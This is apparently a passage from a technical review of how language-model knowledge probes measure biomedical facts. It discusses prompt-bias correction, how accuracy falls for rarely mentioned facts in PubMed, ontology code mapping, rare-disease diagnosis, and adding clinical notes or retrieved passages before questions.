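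They also rechecked 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to the model GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly, and found that it had probably used a shortcut for 510 of them. The same check would be easy to run in medicine, using invented diseases ending in "-oma" or "-itis" to measure how much of a symptom list comes from the ending alone.

### Subtracting the prompt's preference

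A researcher who can measure a prompt's preference can also try to remove it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, ran each prompt once with the subject and once with a placeholder, and subtracted one output vector from the other before the output layer:

score(*i*) = *W*ᵢ·(*h*_subject − *h*_hidden) + *b*ᵢ

Because the softmax works with exponentials, this is the same as ranking the answers by

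[ P(*i* | subject) / P(*i* | hidden) ] × exp(*b*ᵢ)

Apart from the fixed offset *b*ᵢ, an answer moves up if the subject makes it more likely than the template alone does. Suppose the model gives pain 40% for measles, and headache, fever and rash 20% each. Dividing by the probabilities from the earlier example, where the subject was hidden (55%, 25%, 15% and 5%), gives 0.73 for pain, 0.80 for headache, 1.33 for fever and 4.00 for rash, so rash, the correct answer, moves to the top.

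The table shows the effect on the smaller BERT, which chose from a list of candidate answers of the right type.

| Prompt | LAMA before | LAMA after | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Accuracy fell on LAMA, where the answers models predict most often are often correct, and rose on WIKI-UNI, where they seldom are. OptiPrompt's lead over manual prompts on LAMA shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7, which supports the suspicion that trained prompts gain mostly by learning the common answers. With manual prompts, the accuracy of Llama 2, a model that generates text, also fell on LAMA, from 51.9% to 48.4%, and rose on WIKI-UNI, from 27.5% to 31.9%.

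Xu and colleagues say that scores on LAMA fall because the correction removes undeserved points. With trained prompts, up to about 90% of the newly wrong answers were on questions whose correct answer was one the prompt favors regardless of subject. But the correction lowers the score of a favored answer even when the model had a good reason to choose it, so some of the lost answers may have reflected real knowledge. This matters more for symptoms than for capital cities, because so many diseases cause fatigue that a method that penalizes "fatigue" for being common would often penalize the right answer.

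The same paper includes a baseline that would suit BioLAMA. It takes the answer a model ranks highest when the subject is hidden and uses that answer for every question in the relation. On LAMA, this baseline scored 5.2% with manual prompts and 16.5% with OptiPrompt. Unlike the majority baseline, it uses only information the model has, so the gap between its score and the model's score shows how much the subject adds.

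Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, use a similar ratio to score single facts. Their measure, KaRR, is the geometric mean of two ratios. The first is how much more likely the answer becomes when the prompt names this subject instead of others, and the second is the same comparison for the relation. If "rash" is 4 times as likely for measles as for other diseases, and 9 times as likely after a question about symptoms as after other questions about measles, the score is √(4 × 9) = 6. KaRR agreed better with human ratings of the models than LAMA's accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.17), though 0.43 is still modest.

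Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and gave models questions in which all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. The correlation between being right and choosing a popular option was strongly negative, but the design nearly guarantees this, because the right option is always the least popular.

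Accuracy is better evidence, but the results are mixed. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with random wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, so popular wrong answers misled these stronger models somewhat. The team's correction, which divides out an estimate of popularity's influence, gained up to 54.1 points under strong pressure from popular options. In that setting, though, lowering the scores of popular options helps even a model without the relevant knowledge.

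*RBCorr* (2026) also corrects answer preferences using log probabilities, and reports that these values depend heavily on the model, the dataset and the prompt format. A correction calculated for one medical template may therefore not work for another.

### Favorite answers and frequent mentions

BioLAMA's bias analysis counts how often a model gives each answer, but not how often the training text mentions it. It therefore cannot show whether the models answer "pain" and "ESR1" so often because these terms are common in medical papers.

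The prompt for protein activity was trained on 541 questions from the CTD, and if ESR1 was a frequent answer there, the prompt could have learned to favor it regardless of how often it appears in PubMed. Favored answers also change with the question. For several cancers, Bio-LM's first answer about genetic abnormalities was the inactivation of TP53, and ESR1 did not appear. In the LAMA example, replacing "used to work in" with "was born in" changed the cities BERT favored, although each city's frequency in the training text was the same. If frequency explains the favored answers, what matters is probably how often an answer appears near particular words, not how often it appears overall.

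Settling whether the answer depends on the subject would require changing the training text, or at least using counts from it. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) causally links general models' answers to properties of their training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) still lists prompt bias and co-occurrence among the shortcuts that can be mistaken for stored facts, and reports that LAMA and the multilingual sets built on it were not designed for removing facts from the training text. BioLAMA was not designed for this either, but its questions can be matched to counts from PubMed.

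## Measuring how accuracy falls for rarely mentioned facts

Before matching probing questions to PubMed counts, a researcher has to decide what to count. A fact can be rare in at least four senses, and the corresponding counts can differ widely.

### Four kinds of frequency

One example is the triple (colchicine, treats, gout) with four invented abstracts. The first reports a trial in which colchicine shortened gout attacks. The second describes a patient with gout who died of a colchicine overdose. The third is about colchicine for inflammation around the heart, and the fourth is about diet and gout.

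- Subject mentions: three abstracts mention colchicine.
- Object mentions: three abstracts mention gout.
- Co-occurrence count: two abstracts mention both.
- Supporting papers: one abstract, the trial report, states that colchicine treats gout.

If models learn facts from sentences that state them, the number of supporting papers is the most relevant measure, but finding it means reading every document. Researchers therefore use the co-occurrence count, |D(s, o)|, where D(s, o) is the set of documents that mention both the subject *s* and the object *o*. This count does not depend on the relation, so the false triple (colchicine, causes, gout) would get the same count as the true triple (colchicine, treats, gout).

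In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) checked how well co-occurrence counts approximate the number of documents that support a fact. For each of 300 general trivia questions, they read one document that had been counted. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. If the same held in medicine, a fact whose two entities appear together in nine documents would have about three that support it.

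Mentions of the subject or the object alone are easier to count than documents that mention both, but these counts can be high even when a fact linking the two is rarely mentioned. Across all questions, the subject, object and shared-document counts each correlated with accuracy. Among questions whose subject and object shared fewer than five documents, the subject and object counts did not predict accuracy.

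### What the general studies found

Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, in text collections of up to 825 gigabytes each. The largest model they tested, BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

On a second question set, people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest shared documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the shared documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply if they had originally had many shared documents, and hardly changed if they had had few. This is good evidence that shared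 documents improve accuracy, although deleting them removed about 30% of the training text.

In 2023 Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and reported a strong correlation between popularity and accuracy. For *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia alone and recorded which entities each piece of text mentioned. Their models answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through its training and found that the link between frequency and accuracy emerged early and grew stronger.

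Even when two names often appear together, a model may learn only a loose association between them. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) trained models further on passages that stated each invented fact in ten different wordings. Afterwards, the models gave the fact's object nearly the same probability whether the prompt stated the fact or negated it.

### Counting documents in PubMed

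Medical names are harder to match than the names in trivia questions. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, counted documents for medical triples in three steps:

1. Tag the entities. PubTator, an automatic tagging tool, had already marked the biomedical names in 37 million PubMed abstracts.
2. Link them to the database. SapBERT, the model trained on medical synonyms, matched each name in a triple to the tagged names, so that "hypertension" also matched "high blood pressure".
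3. Count the abstracts that contain both the subject and the object.

Each step can introduce errors. PubTator tags genes, genetic variants, diseases, chemicals, species and cell lines, but not body parts. The triples include relations such as "finding site", which links a disease to the organ it affects. If the object of such a triple were the kidney, it would have no tag of its own, so its count would be too low, or too high if SapBERT matched it to a tag such as "kidney disease".

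SapBERT compares names by the closeness of their vectors, so it could also merge two related diseases. Abbreviations can cause errors too, since "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or retinoic acid. When Gottesman and colleagues searched Wikipedia text for an entity's names as plain strings, the share of correct results fell as low as 27%, while linking entities to unique identifiers kept it above 97%.

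Counting whole abstracts adds noise, because an abstract can mention two entities in unrelated sentences. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts only sentences that contain both names, and trains its models on the same text it counts. This stricter rule misses facts stated across two sentences.

Yi and colleagues report that a human check found relevant documents for most questions, but one of their examples looks wrong. They count about 23 papers that mention Evans syndrome, a blood disorder, and more than 106,000 that mention type 1 diabetes. Doctors have written about Evans syndrome since the 1950s, and far more than 23 papers discuss it, so the count probably missed most of them.

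Random errors of this kind put some frequently mentioned facts in the rare group, which makes rare and common facts look more alike than they are. Errors that affect one relation more than others are worse. For example, if the counts for body parts are too low, the rare group gets too many questions about body parts, and its score partly reflects how hard those questions are.

### The CliKT test

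Yi and colleagues built a set called CliKT from triples in SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology. It has 21 relations and 102,167 triples, 28,375 of them for testing. They defined the long tail as triples with fewer than 10 shared documents.

| Shared documents | Test triples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 22,952 | 80.9% |
| 10 to 99 | 4,110 | 14.5% |
| 100 to 999 | 1,103 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 or more | 210 | 0.7% |

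A template turned each triple into a question, such as "What is Diabetes treated by?", and an answer counted as correct only if it was the triple's object. The main models were BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM, both trained mostly on PubMed, and the general models Llama2 and GPT-J. All four generate text from left to right, so none is a masked language model.

Accuracy fell as the number of shared documents fell. BioMedLM's accuracy was 22.86% lower on the long tail than on triples with 1,000 or more shared documents, and Llama2's was 16.86% lower. These drops are relative, so a 22.86% drop from an accuracy of 35% would leave 27%.

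The size of the drop is uncertain because the common group is small. At 35% accuracy, the standard error for 210 questions is about 3.3 points, so the true drop in this example could easily be half or one and a half times as large as the measured drop. For Llama2, PubMed counts also only roughly reflect the training text, most of which came from elsewhere.

Yi and colleagues then used knowledge editing, which inserts a single fact into a trained model, usually by changing its weights. After editing with ROME, the best method, BioMedLM reproduced the inserted fact about 98% of the time, whether the fact was rare or common. Its accuracy on reworded questions was 68.4% for the rarest facts and 72.5% for the most common. On the original test questions, the edited model was still 16.15% less accurate on long-tail facts.

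### One subject, several correct answers

The groups differ in more than rarity. In the long tail, 90.4% of the triples are one-to-many, and this share falls as the number of shared documents rises. One-to-many triples are harder for every model in the comparison. BioGPT's accuracy was about 116% higher on one-to-one triples than on one-to-many triples. On one-to-one triples, accuracy hardly changed with the number of shared documents.

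Testing each correct object separately explains at least part of the difficulty, as with asthma's 474 listed symptoms. Suppose a database lists five symptoms of hepatitis (an invented count), each as its own triple, and a model answers "jaundice" when asked for a symptom.

| Correct symptom in the triple | Shared documents | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| jaundice | 4,000 | jaundice | 1 |
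| fatigue | 900 | jaundice | 0 |
| dark urine | 60 | jaundice | 0 |
| joint pain | 6 | jaundice | 0 |
| itching | 4 | jaundice | 0 |

The model gave a true answer all five times but scored only 20%, the highest possible score on this disease for a model with a single preferred answer. The highest possible score is 100% for a fact with only one correct object.

A group with more one-to-many triples will therefore score lower even if the model has learned its facts equally well. This can explain some of BioMedLM's drop, but probably not all of it. On the long tail, its accuracy was 42.19% higher on one-to-one triples than on one-to-many ones. If accuracy on each type were the same in every frequency group, about 83% of the common triples would have to be one-to-one to produce the whole drop. Accuracy on one-to-many triples also rose steadily with the count, which a change in the proportion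 of each type cannot explain.

That rise does not prove that frequency matters, because the hepatitis example shows the same rise even if the model has learned all five symptoms. The model scores 100% on triples with 1,000 or more shared documents and 0% in every other group. "Jaundice" is both the symptom that appears most often with hepatitis and the answer the model ranks first, so the only triple scored as correct is also the one with the highest count. One-to-one facts have only one correct answer, which would explain why their accuracy stays level.

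Masked models seem biased toward the object that appears most often with the subject. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* tested 32 of these models on general facts. For each subject, it compared the object that shares the most sentences with the subject against the runner-up, and some of its prompts deliberately expressed a different relation. The smaller BERT was 18.5 points more likely to predict an object if that object appeared most often with the subject, and the larger BERT was 19.8 points more likely. The effect was close to zero in models with random weights. It varied widely by relation, from almost nothing for occupations to nearly 58 points for capital cities. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the sentence counts and the predictions, an assumption that, according to the paper, cannot be tested.

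A model that gives the same few answers whatever the subject would show a larger drop in accuracy on rarely mentioned facts. For example, "pain" appears in abstracts about most diseases, so triples with "pain" as their object tend to have high counts, and a model that always answered "pain" would do best on common facts.

Yi and colleagues attribute the low scores on the long tail mainly to one-to-many facts, which they say make a model's output less likely to match the correct answer. They treat this as a difficulty for the models, but in the hepatitis example the scoring is at fault. Two changes would separate the effect of one-to-many facts from that of frequency. Scoring could exclude the other correct objects from the ranking before testing each one, as LAMA does, and the comparison could include only subjects with the same number of correct objects. If accuracy still rose with the mention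 count after both changes, frequency would be the likely cause.

The finding that accuracy stays level on one-to-one triples also needs checking. Some SNOMED CT questions contain their answer, as when the finding site of a fracture of the femur is the femur, and Yi and colleagues describe no filter for them. If many one-to-one questions are like this, they would be easy at any mention count and could hide a real effect of frequency.

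### Matching terms to identifiers

Asking a model for a term's code in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard list of signs and symptoms, avoids both problems. Each term has one code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes are arbitrary, so a model cannot work one out from the name.

Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 HPO terms and 1,839 Gene Ontology (GO) terms that describe where proteins sit in a cell. They also asked for the database codes of about 4,000 human proteins and the symbols of the matching genes. To estimate how often GPT-4 had seen each item, they counted papers in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. The last two columns show how strongly each count correlates with a correct answer.

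| Task | Mean papers with the identifier | Accuracy | Correlation with identifier count | Correlation with term count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 1 | 8% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| GO term to code | 17 | 35% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Protein to database code | 29 | 46% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Protein to gene symbol | 11,366 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One of the paper's tables lists accuracy as 67% for GO terms and 53% for protein codes, but the counts of correct answers in that table fit the lower figures.

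The team ranked the terms in each task by how often their identifiers appear and split them into 20 groups of equal size. For HPO, only the top group had good accuracy, and the other 19 had high error rates. For GO terms and protein codes, accuracy declined steadily from the top group to the bottom one. A logistic regression on the HPO counts identified 462 terms whose codes are common enough that GPT-4 should get them right. GPT-4 got 57% of these right, compared with 7% of the other 18,338.

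How often a term appears in papers made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. HPO terms appear in more than 22,000 papers on average, yet GPT-4 gave the right code for only 8% of them, because papers rarely print the code. Similarly, papers can mention a disease often but rarely state a particular fact about it.

Gene symbols are the exception. They are built from the names of genes and proteins, as NEFL is from "neurofilament light chain", so a model can often work out the symbol from the name. Even in the least common groups, symbols appear in more than 100 papers on average, so the test provides little evidence about rarely mentioned genes.

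In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) repeated the HPO and GO tasks with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and compared nine possible predictors of success. The strongest were how many times a term had been used in databases to describe a disease or protein, whether it had been used at all, and how often its identifier appeared in papers. The length of a term and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little. About 40% of HPO terms and 54% of GO terms had never been used this way, and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% and 0.4% of these.

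HPO codes that begin with three zeros were also easier. Hier and colleagues attribute this to the way models split numbers into tokens. But the low numbers may have gone to basic terms when the list was new, in which case the zeros partly reflect the terms' popularity.

Together, these results show that frequency matters for one-to-one facts when nothing in the question hints at the answer. They don't show how much frequency matters for medical facts, because a code is a string of digits that a model has to memorize exactly, while a treatment or a symptom fits with other things it has learned.

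Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question, which co-occurrence counts can't capture because they are the same in both directions. In *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), GPT-4o gave the right code for 35.6% of GO terms but the right term for only 18.4% of GO codes. For HPO, the figures were 8.8% and 0.2%. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that papers usually print the term before the code, which helps a model that predicts text from left to right. Masked models use the words on both sides of a gap, so the difference may be smaller for them.

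### Rare diseases

Doctors usually call a disease rare because few people have it, even if papers mention it often. Progeria, for example, affects very few children, but it is famous and many papers discuss it.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients with genetic diseases and asked for a diagnosis. Eight small open models ranked the right disease first for about 40% of patients when the disease affected at least 10 people per million, and for at most 4.6% when it affected fewer. Larger models from the DeepSeek-V4 family scored 15.8% to 22.4% on the rarest diseases. A simple program that compares the patient's findings with curated disease profiles scored 25.6%.

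A few diseases with many patients account for much of the drop. When Jiang and colleagues averaged over diseases instead of patients, the drop shrank to between twofold and sixfold. They also compared common and rare diseases that appear equally often in text, and the gap remained. This suggests that prevalence matters for reasons other than exposure, such as how distinctive a disease's symptoms are, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out exposure.

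### What researchers have counted for masked models

Nearly all the evidence above comes from models that generate text from left to right. Some studies have examined frequency in masked models, but they counted other kinds of frequency or tested other kinds of facts. Petroni and colleagues, for example, found a link between BERT's accuracy and object mentions for general facts. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that very small masked models, with about a million parameters, are more accurate on facts that occur more often in their training text.

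Zhang, Wan and Wang (2023) ran the most direct test on biomedical models in *Injecting Knowledge into Biomedical Pre-trained Models via Polymorphism and Synonymous Substitution*. They sampled three groups of BioLAMA questions by how often the subject appears in their text collection, and tested PubMedBERT on each. Its Acc@1 was 7.3% for rare subjects, 7.6% for moderately common ones and 9.6% for common ones.

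The trend is in the expected direction but is weak evidence. The main text gives neither the cut-offs nor the number of questions in each group, so the 2.3-point gap could be partly due to chance. BioLAMA's scoring may also exaggerate the gap, since it accepts any listed object and well-studied diseases probably have longer lists. In CliKT, by contrast, a question with many correct answers is harder.

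Zhang and colleagues also tried changing how often names appear in the training text. They continued PubMedBERT's training on about 185,000 documents, randomly replacing a fifth of the recognized medical names with related and often rarer names from the UMLS. With manual prompts, Acc@1 on the UMLS questions rose from 5.15% to 6.06%. The same extra training without the replacements gave 5.33%, so the replacements added about 0.7 points. Because the questions also come from the UMLS, some of that gain may come from relationships between names that the replacements carried over.

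Nobody seems to have matched BioLAMA or MedLAMA questions to co-occurrence counts. The claim that biomedical masked models do worse on facts that few papers mention is therefore inferred from other kinds of models, from general facts and from counts of the subject alone. The fine-tuned classifiers that favored common drugs don't supply the missing evidence, since much of their preference came from the fine-tuning data. A direct test would take little work because PubTator's tags are public and PubMedBERT was trained on PubMed. It would need to compare questions with the same relation and the same number of correct answers, and leave out those whose answer appears in the question.

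## Adding text before the question

A model may fail to recall a fact it has learned because the prompt is too unlike the sentences that state it. In *Context Variance Evaluation*, Yao and colleagues argue that this is a bigger problem for rare facts than for common ones. Many abstracts mention cough together with asthma, in varied wording, so almost any template resembles some of them. A fact that appears in only three abstracts has at most a few wordings, and a model might recall it only when the prompt resembles one of them.

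The team's remedy is to put a passage before the prompt, such as a doctor's note listing several symptoms. Masked models tend to fill a blank with words from the surrounding text, so the passage loosely narrows the likely answers. In their health-record study, Yao and colleagues compare this to how doctors work. Few doctors can list every symptom of every disease, but they can often diagnose a patient from the symptoms in the notes.

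A passage could therefore help by resembling the training text or by narrowing the choice of answers. The second is more likely here, because a hospital note will rarely repeat the wording of the few abstracts that state a rare fact. But narrowing the choice also helps with facts the model never learned, so a higher score with a passage doesn't show that the model had already learned the fact. Neither study sorts its results by how often a fact appears in the literature, so neither can show that passages help more with rare facts than with common ones.

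### Finding the notes and cutting them up

The health-record study covers one relation, from diseases to their symptoms. The facts come from the BIOS database, which covers 3,459 diseases after the team's clean-up. The passages come from 18,867 notes from UMass Memorial Hospital. These notes share a layout, with separate sections for what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the diagnosis and the plan. For each triple, the team followed the same steps:

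1. Find every note whose diagnosis section names the disease and no other disease. With a single diagnosis, the symptoms in the note probably belong to it.
2. Keep the notes in which the patient's account mentions the target symptom.
3. Tag every symptom in the account with a program.
4. Cut the account into segments that each name one symptom, and put the segment with the target in front of the prompt.
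5. Add the neighboring segments one at a time, alternating between left and right, and ask the question again after each addition.

*Context Variance Evaluation* uses a note about a nasal polyp to show how a passage is cut into segments. The target is discolored nasal discharge. The nearest symptom to its left is a sick feeling in the chest, and the nearest to its right is postnasal drip. The first segment is the text between these two, so the target is the only symptom it includes. The second segment extends left to include the sick feeling and stops before heartburn, and the third extends right to include postnasal drip and stops before nasal stuffiness. Adding text in steps also lets the team track how each symptom's rank changes, which they later use to test for copying.

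The prompts were BioLAMA's handwritten ones, and the models could answer with any string of tokens. The prompts averaged about 7 tokens on their own, 78 with the first segment added and 211 with seven segments.

The second step requires only that the note mention the symptom, even if the patient does not have it. In one published example, the target is fever and the note says the patient does not have any fevers.

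### Accuracy with and without a passage

The table gives Acc@1 / Acc@5 in percent. The last column averages over passages of all lengths. The last four models are versions of Bio-LM.

| Model | No passage | First segment | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 / 16.1 | 10.8 / 22.6 | 6.9 / 19.8 |
| BioBERT | 10.0 / 28.9 | 22.8 / 51.7 | 12.4 / 38.2 |
| RoBERTa | 11.0 / 21.8 | 11.9 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 28.8 |
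| RoBERTa + PubMed | 9.4 / 24.3 | 17.2 / 46.2 | 10.0 / 33.8 |
| RoBERTa + PubMed, PubMed vocabulary | 13.4 / 28.1 | 21.3 / 44.7 | 11.9 / 32.4 |
| RoBERTa + PubMed + MIMIC-III | 10.6 / 28.5 | 14.1 / 38.1 | 9.0 / 29.1 |
| RoBERTa + PubMed + MIMIC-III, PubMed vocabulary | 10.2 / 27.3 | 14.2 / 33.6 | 7.4 / 23.3 |

Every model did better with the first segment added, and BioBERT's Acc@5 rose from 28.9% to 51.7%. Longer passages removed much of the gain. Averaged over all lengths, BioBERT's Acc@5 was 38.2%, and the last model in the table fell 4 points below its score without a passage. Four of the seven models ended with a lower Acc@1 than they had without a passage.

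Yao and colleagues say the drop occurs because a model has not learned all the symptoms of a disease, and the ones it hasn't learned act as noise. The drop is surprising because longer passages often include several correct symptoms, and Acc@k accepts any of them.

Another table in the same paper is less favorable. It counts the questions whose correct answer moved into or out of the top five when the team added a passage. With the first segment, BioBERT gained 25.9% of the questions and lost 3.8%. Over all lengths, it gained 11.8% and lost 10.2%, a net gain of less than 2 points, whereas the accuracy table implies a gain of more than 9. By this count, four of the seven models lost more Acc@5 than they gained over all lengths, and six lost more Acc@1. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy between the tables.

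All three prompts printed in the paper have the words "reflux disease" after the disease's name, as in "Virus Diseases reflux disease has symptoms such as". This may be a mistake only in the printed examples, but if the models received these prompts, the extra words probably lowered the scores without a passage and so exaggerated the gains from adding one.

*Context Variance Evaluation* reports much larger gains. Its documents only had to mention both the subject and the target. They came from MIMIC-III, a sample of 50,000 PubMed Central articles, and 50,000 outpatient notes that none of the models had seen in training. The team also made artificial passages by keeping only the names and changing their order. Some of the results follow, again as Acc@1 / Acc@5 in percent.

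| Model | No passage | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0.4 / 57.0 | 32.7 / 68.0 |
| BERT, larger | 0.0 / 0.9 | 25.8 / 66.5 |
| BioBERT | 22.7 / 63.9 | 40.7 / 88.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 11.0 / 21.8 | 57.2 / 87.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger, + PubMed + MIMIC-III | 10.5 / 31.0 | 64.4 / 91.5 |

Some of the no-passage scores look wrong. The smaller BERT's Acc@5 is 57.0% here but 16.1% in the health-record study, and BioBERT's is 63.9% here but 28.9% there. The passages cannot explain these differences, because the models were tested without them. Different questions are also an unlikely explanation, because the smaller RoBERTa has identical no-passage scores in both papers.

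That RoBERTa model's gain also depended heavily on the choice of passages. Its Acc@5 rose from 21.8% to 33.7% with the first segment of a hospital note, but to 87.2% with the passages in the later paper.

### Passages that contain the answer

These scores are hard to interpret because the team searched for passages that contain the answer. The first segment names a single symptom, and that symptom is always correct. A program that copied it would score 100% without any medical knowledge.

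Longer passages are harder, but guessing still works well. If a passage names seven symptoms and only the target is correct, a program that picks five of them at random would include the target 5/7 of the time, or 71%. If the questions were spread evenly over passages with one to seven symptoms, random guessing would average 37% on Acc@1 and 94% on Acc@5. BioBERT averaged 12.4% and 38.2%.

The comparison slightly favors the random program, which receives a list of symptoms, while BioBERT has to find them in the text and spell them correctly. But it shows that even a very high score with a passage would be weak evidence of medical knowledge. The later paper's 91.5% is below the random program's 94%, and passages with several correct symptoms would make guessing even easier.

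The ranking of the models also suggests copying. With passages added, the smaller RoBERTa without additional medical training had an Acc@1 of 57.2%, compared with 40.7% for BioBERT and 41.2% for the same RoBERTa after further training on PubMed. If the scores mostly reflected medical knowledge, training on medical text should not have lowered them.

Yao and colleagues write that the target will nearly always count as known because every passage contains it, so they replace accuracy with a score that sorts rank changes into "understand", "confuse" and "misunderstand".

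### Facts that drop out of the test

The test can include a triple only if some note mentions both the disease and the symptom. The team found suitable notes for 240 of the 3,459 diseases, and these notes covered an average of 17.9% of the listed symptoms. If the 240 diseases have BIOS's average of 14 symptoms, the test covers about 600 of the database's 48,500 disease-symptom facts, or 1.2%.

The missing facts are probably the rarer ones. If the notes came from a random sample of people, a disease that affects one person in 20,000 would appear in about one of the 18,867 notes. That note would be usable only if it listed no other diagnosis, which is unusual for patients with complicated illnesses. Rare symptoms are probably missing too, since a note is more likely to mention a cough than a sign that few patients with the disease have. The proposed remedy for rare facts has therefore been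 tested mostly on common ones.

Coverage also limits how much the method could help in practice. BioBERT's Acc@5 rose by 22.8 points with the first segment, but the gain across the whole database would be about 0.3 points if the facts without a suitable note kept their old scores.

Newer datasets on rare diseases have similar gaps. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a test of rare-disease diagnosis on hospital notes, reports that more than half of the codes in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, have no direct match among the ICD codes that hospitals use. Searching for patients by ICD code would therefore miss many rare diseases. *RareLens* (2026) describes a store of treatment information for rare diseases. Its developers excluded diseases for which Orphanet has no treatment information, leaving 1,021, and found real cases with complete treatment information for only 371 of these.

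### Passages found without the answer

A fairer test would search for passages using only the question. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, did this for general facts, using the LAMA questions and the larger BERT. They compared four kinds of passage:

- A retrieved passage is the first paragraph that a standard word-matching search of Wikipedia returns for the question.
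- An ideal passage is the Wikipedia text that LAMA supplies with each fact, which often contains the answer.
- A misleading passage is the ideal passage for another question about the same relation, with a different answer.
- A generated passage is five sentences that another language model writes in response to the question.

| Passage | All of LAMA | Many-to-many relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 24.3% |
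| Misleading | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| Generated | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| Retrieved | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Ideal | 63.6% | 52.4% |

Retrieval raised top-answer accuracy by 12.3 points, a little over a third of the gain from the ideal passages. The gain from retrieval was 7.7 points on many-to-many relations, which are the closest to medical ones.

Nearly all of the gain came from passages that contained the answer. On LAMA's Wikidata questions, retrieved passages with the answer corrected 14.0% of BERT's answers and changed 2.4% from right to wrong. Retrieved passages without the answer corrected 3.2% and changed 3.9% from right to wrong, so they did slightly more harm than good. For example, when asked without a passage what interleukin 6, an immune protein, is a subclass of, BERT's top answer was "proteins". With a retrieved paragraph about how exercise raises interleukin 6 levels, its top answer became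 "insulin".

Misleading passages lowered BERT's score by only 0.5 points when special tokens marked the question and the passage as separate texts, but by 12.4 points when the researchers joined them into one text. Petroni and colleagues suggest that the separation helped because BERT was also trained to predict whether one text follows another. BERT classified 10% to 14% of the misleading passages as following from the question, compared with about 90% of the retrieved ones. RoBERTa, which was not trained on this task, was more vulnerable to misleading passages.

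This matters for the hospital notes because five of the seven models in the health-record study are versions of RoBERTa. Yao and colleagues also describe simply joining the note to the prompt. An irrelevant note would probably harm these models more than it harmed BERT in the separated format, and a search run without the answer would return many irrelevant notes.

### Does the search favor common topics?

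Petroni and colleagues used a search that matches words. Many newer systems use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the question and every passage into vectors, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. If the search favors well-known topics, adding the passages it returns could bring back the bias they were supposed to fix.

Delile, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Based Retriever Captures the Long Tail of Biomedical Knowledge*, tested this on 86,166 PubMed articles, split into about 731,000 sentences. They asked for the known drug targets for eight diseases, including asthma and Parkinson's disease. They were concerned that frequently mentioned genes could crowd out others in the search results. For example, if 1,000 sentences link asthma to a famous gene and five link it to an obscure one, a search for the 250 closest sentences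 could return only sentences about the famous gene.

Their alternative searches for articles on each gene or drug separately. Programs first tag the genes, diseases and chemicals in every sentence, and a version of PubMedBERT predicts which pairs the sentence connects. These entities and connections form a network, with sentences attached to both. For a question about asthma, the search goes through each entity linked to asthma and selects the articles for which no other article is both newer and more cited.

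To score the two methods, the team used articles that experts had labeled with both the disease and at least one gene, about 55 per disease. In the first 250 sentences, the network search found 43% of these articles and the dense search found 17%. The dense search's sentences also came from fewer than half as many topic clusters as the network search's. Averaging the two rankings worked better than either method alone, and scored about twice as high as the network search when only 50 sentences were returned.

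The results show that dense search returns a narrow range of articles, but they are weaker evidence that it neglects rare facts. Most of the eight diseases are common, and the only clearly rare one, pulmonary arterial hypertension, had just two labeled articles. Delile and colleagues did not sort the articles they found by how often the gene appears in the literature. The scoring may also favor the network, which consists of genes, diseases and chemicals, because it only counts articles labeled with a gene and a disease. Choosing articles partly by citations also works against obscure findings. The team did not test whether better retrieval led to better answers.

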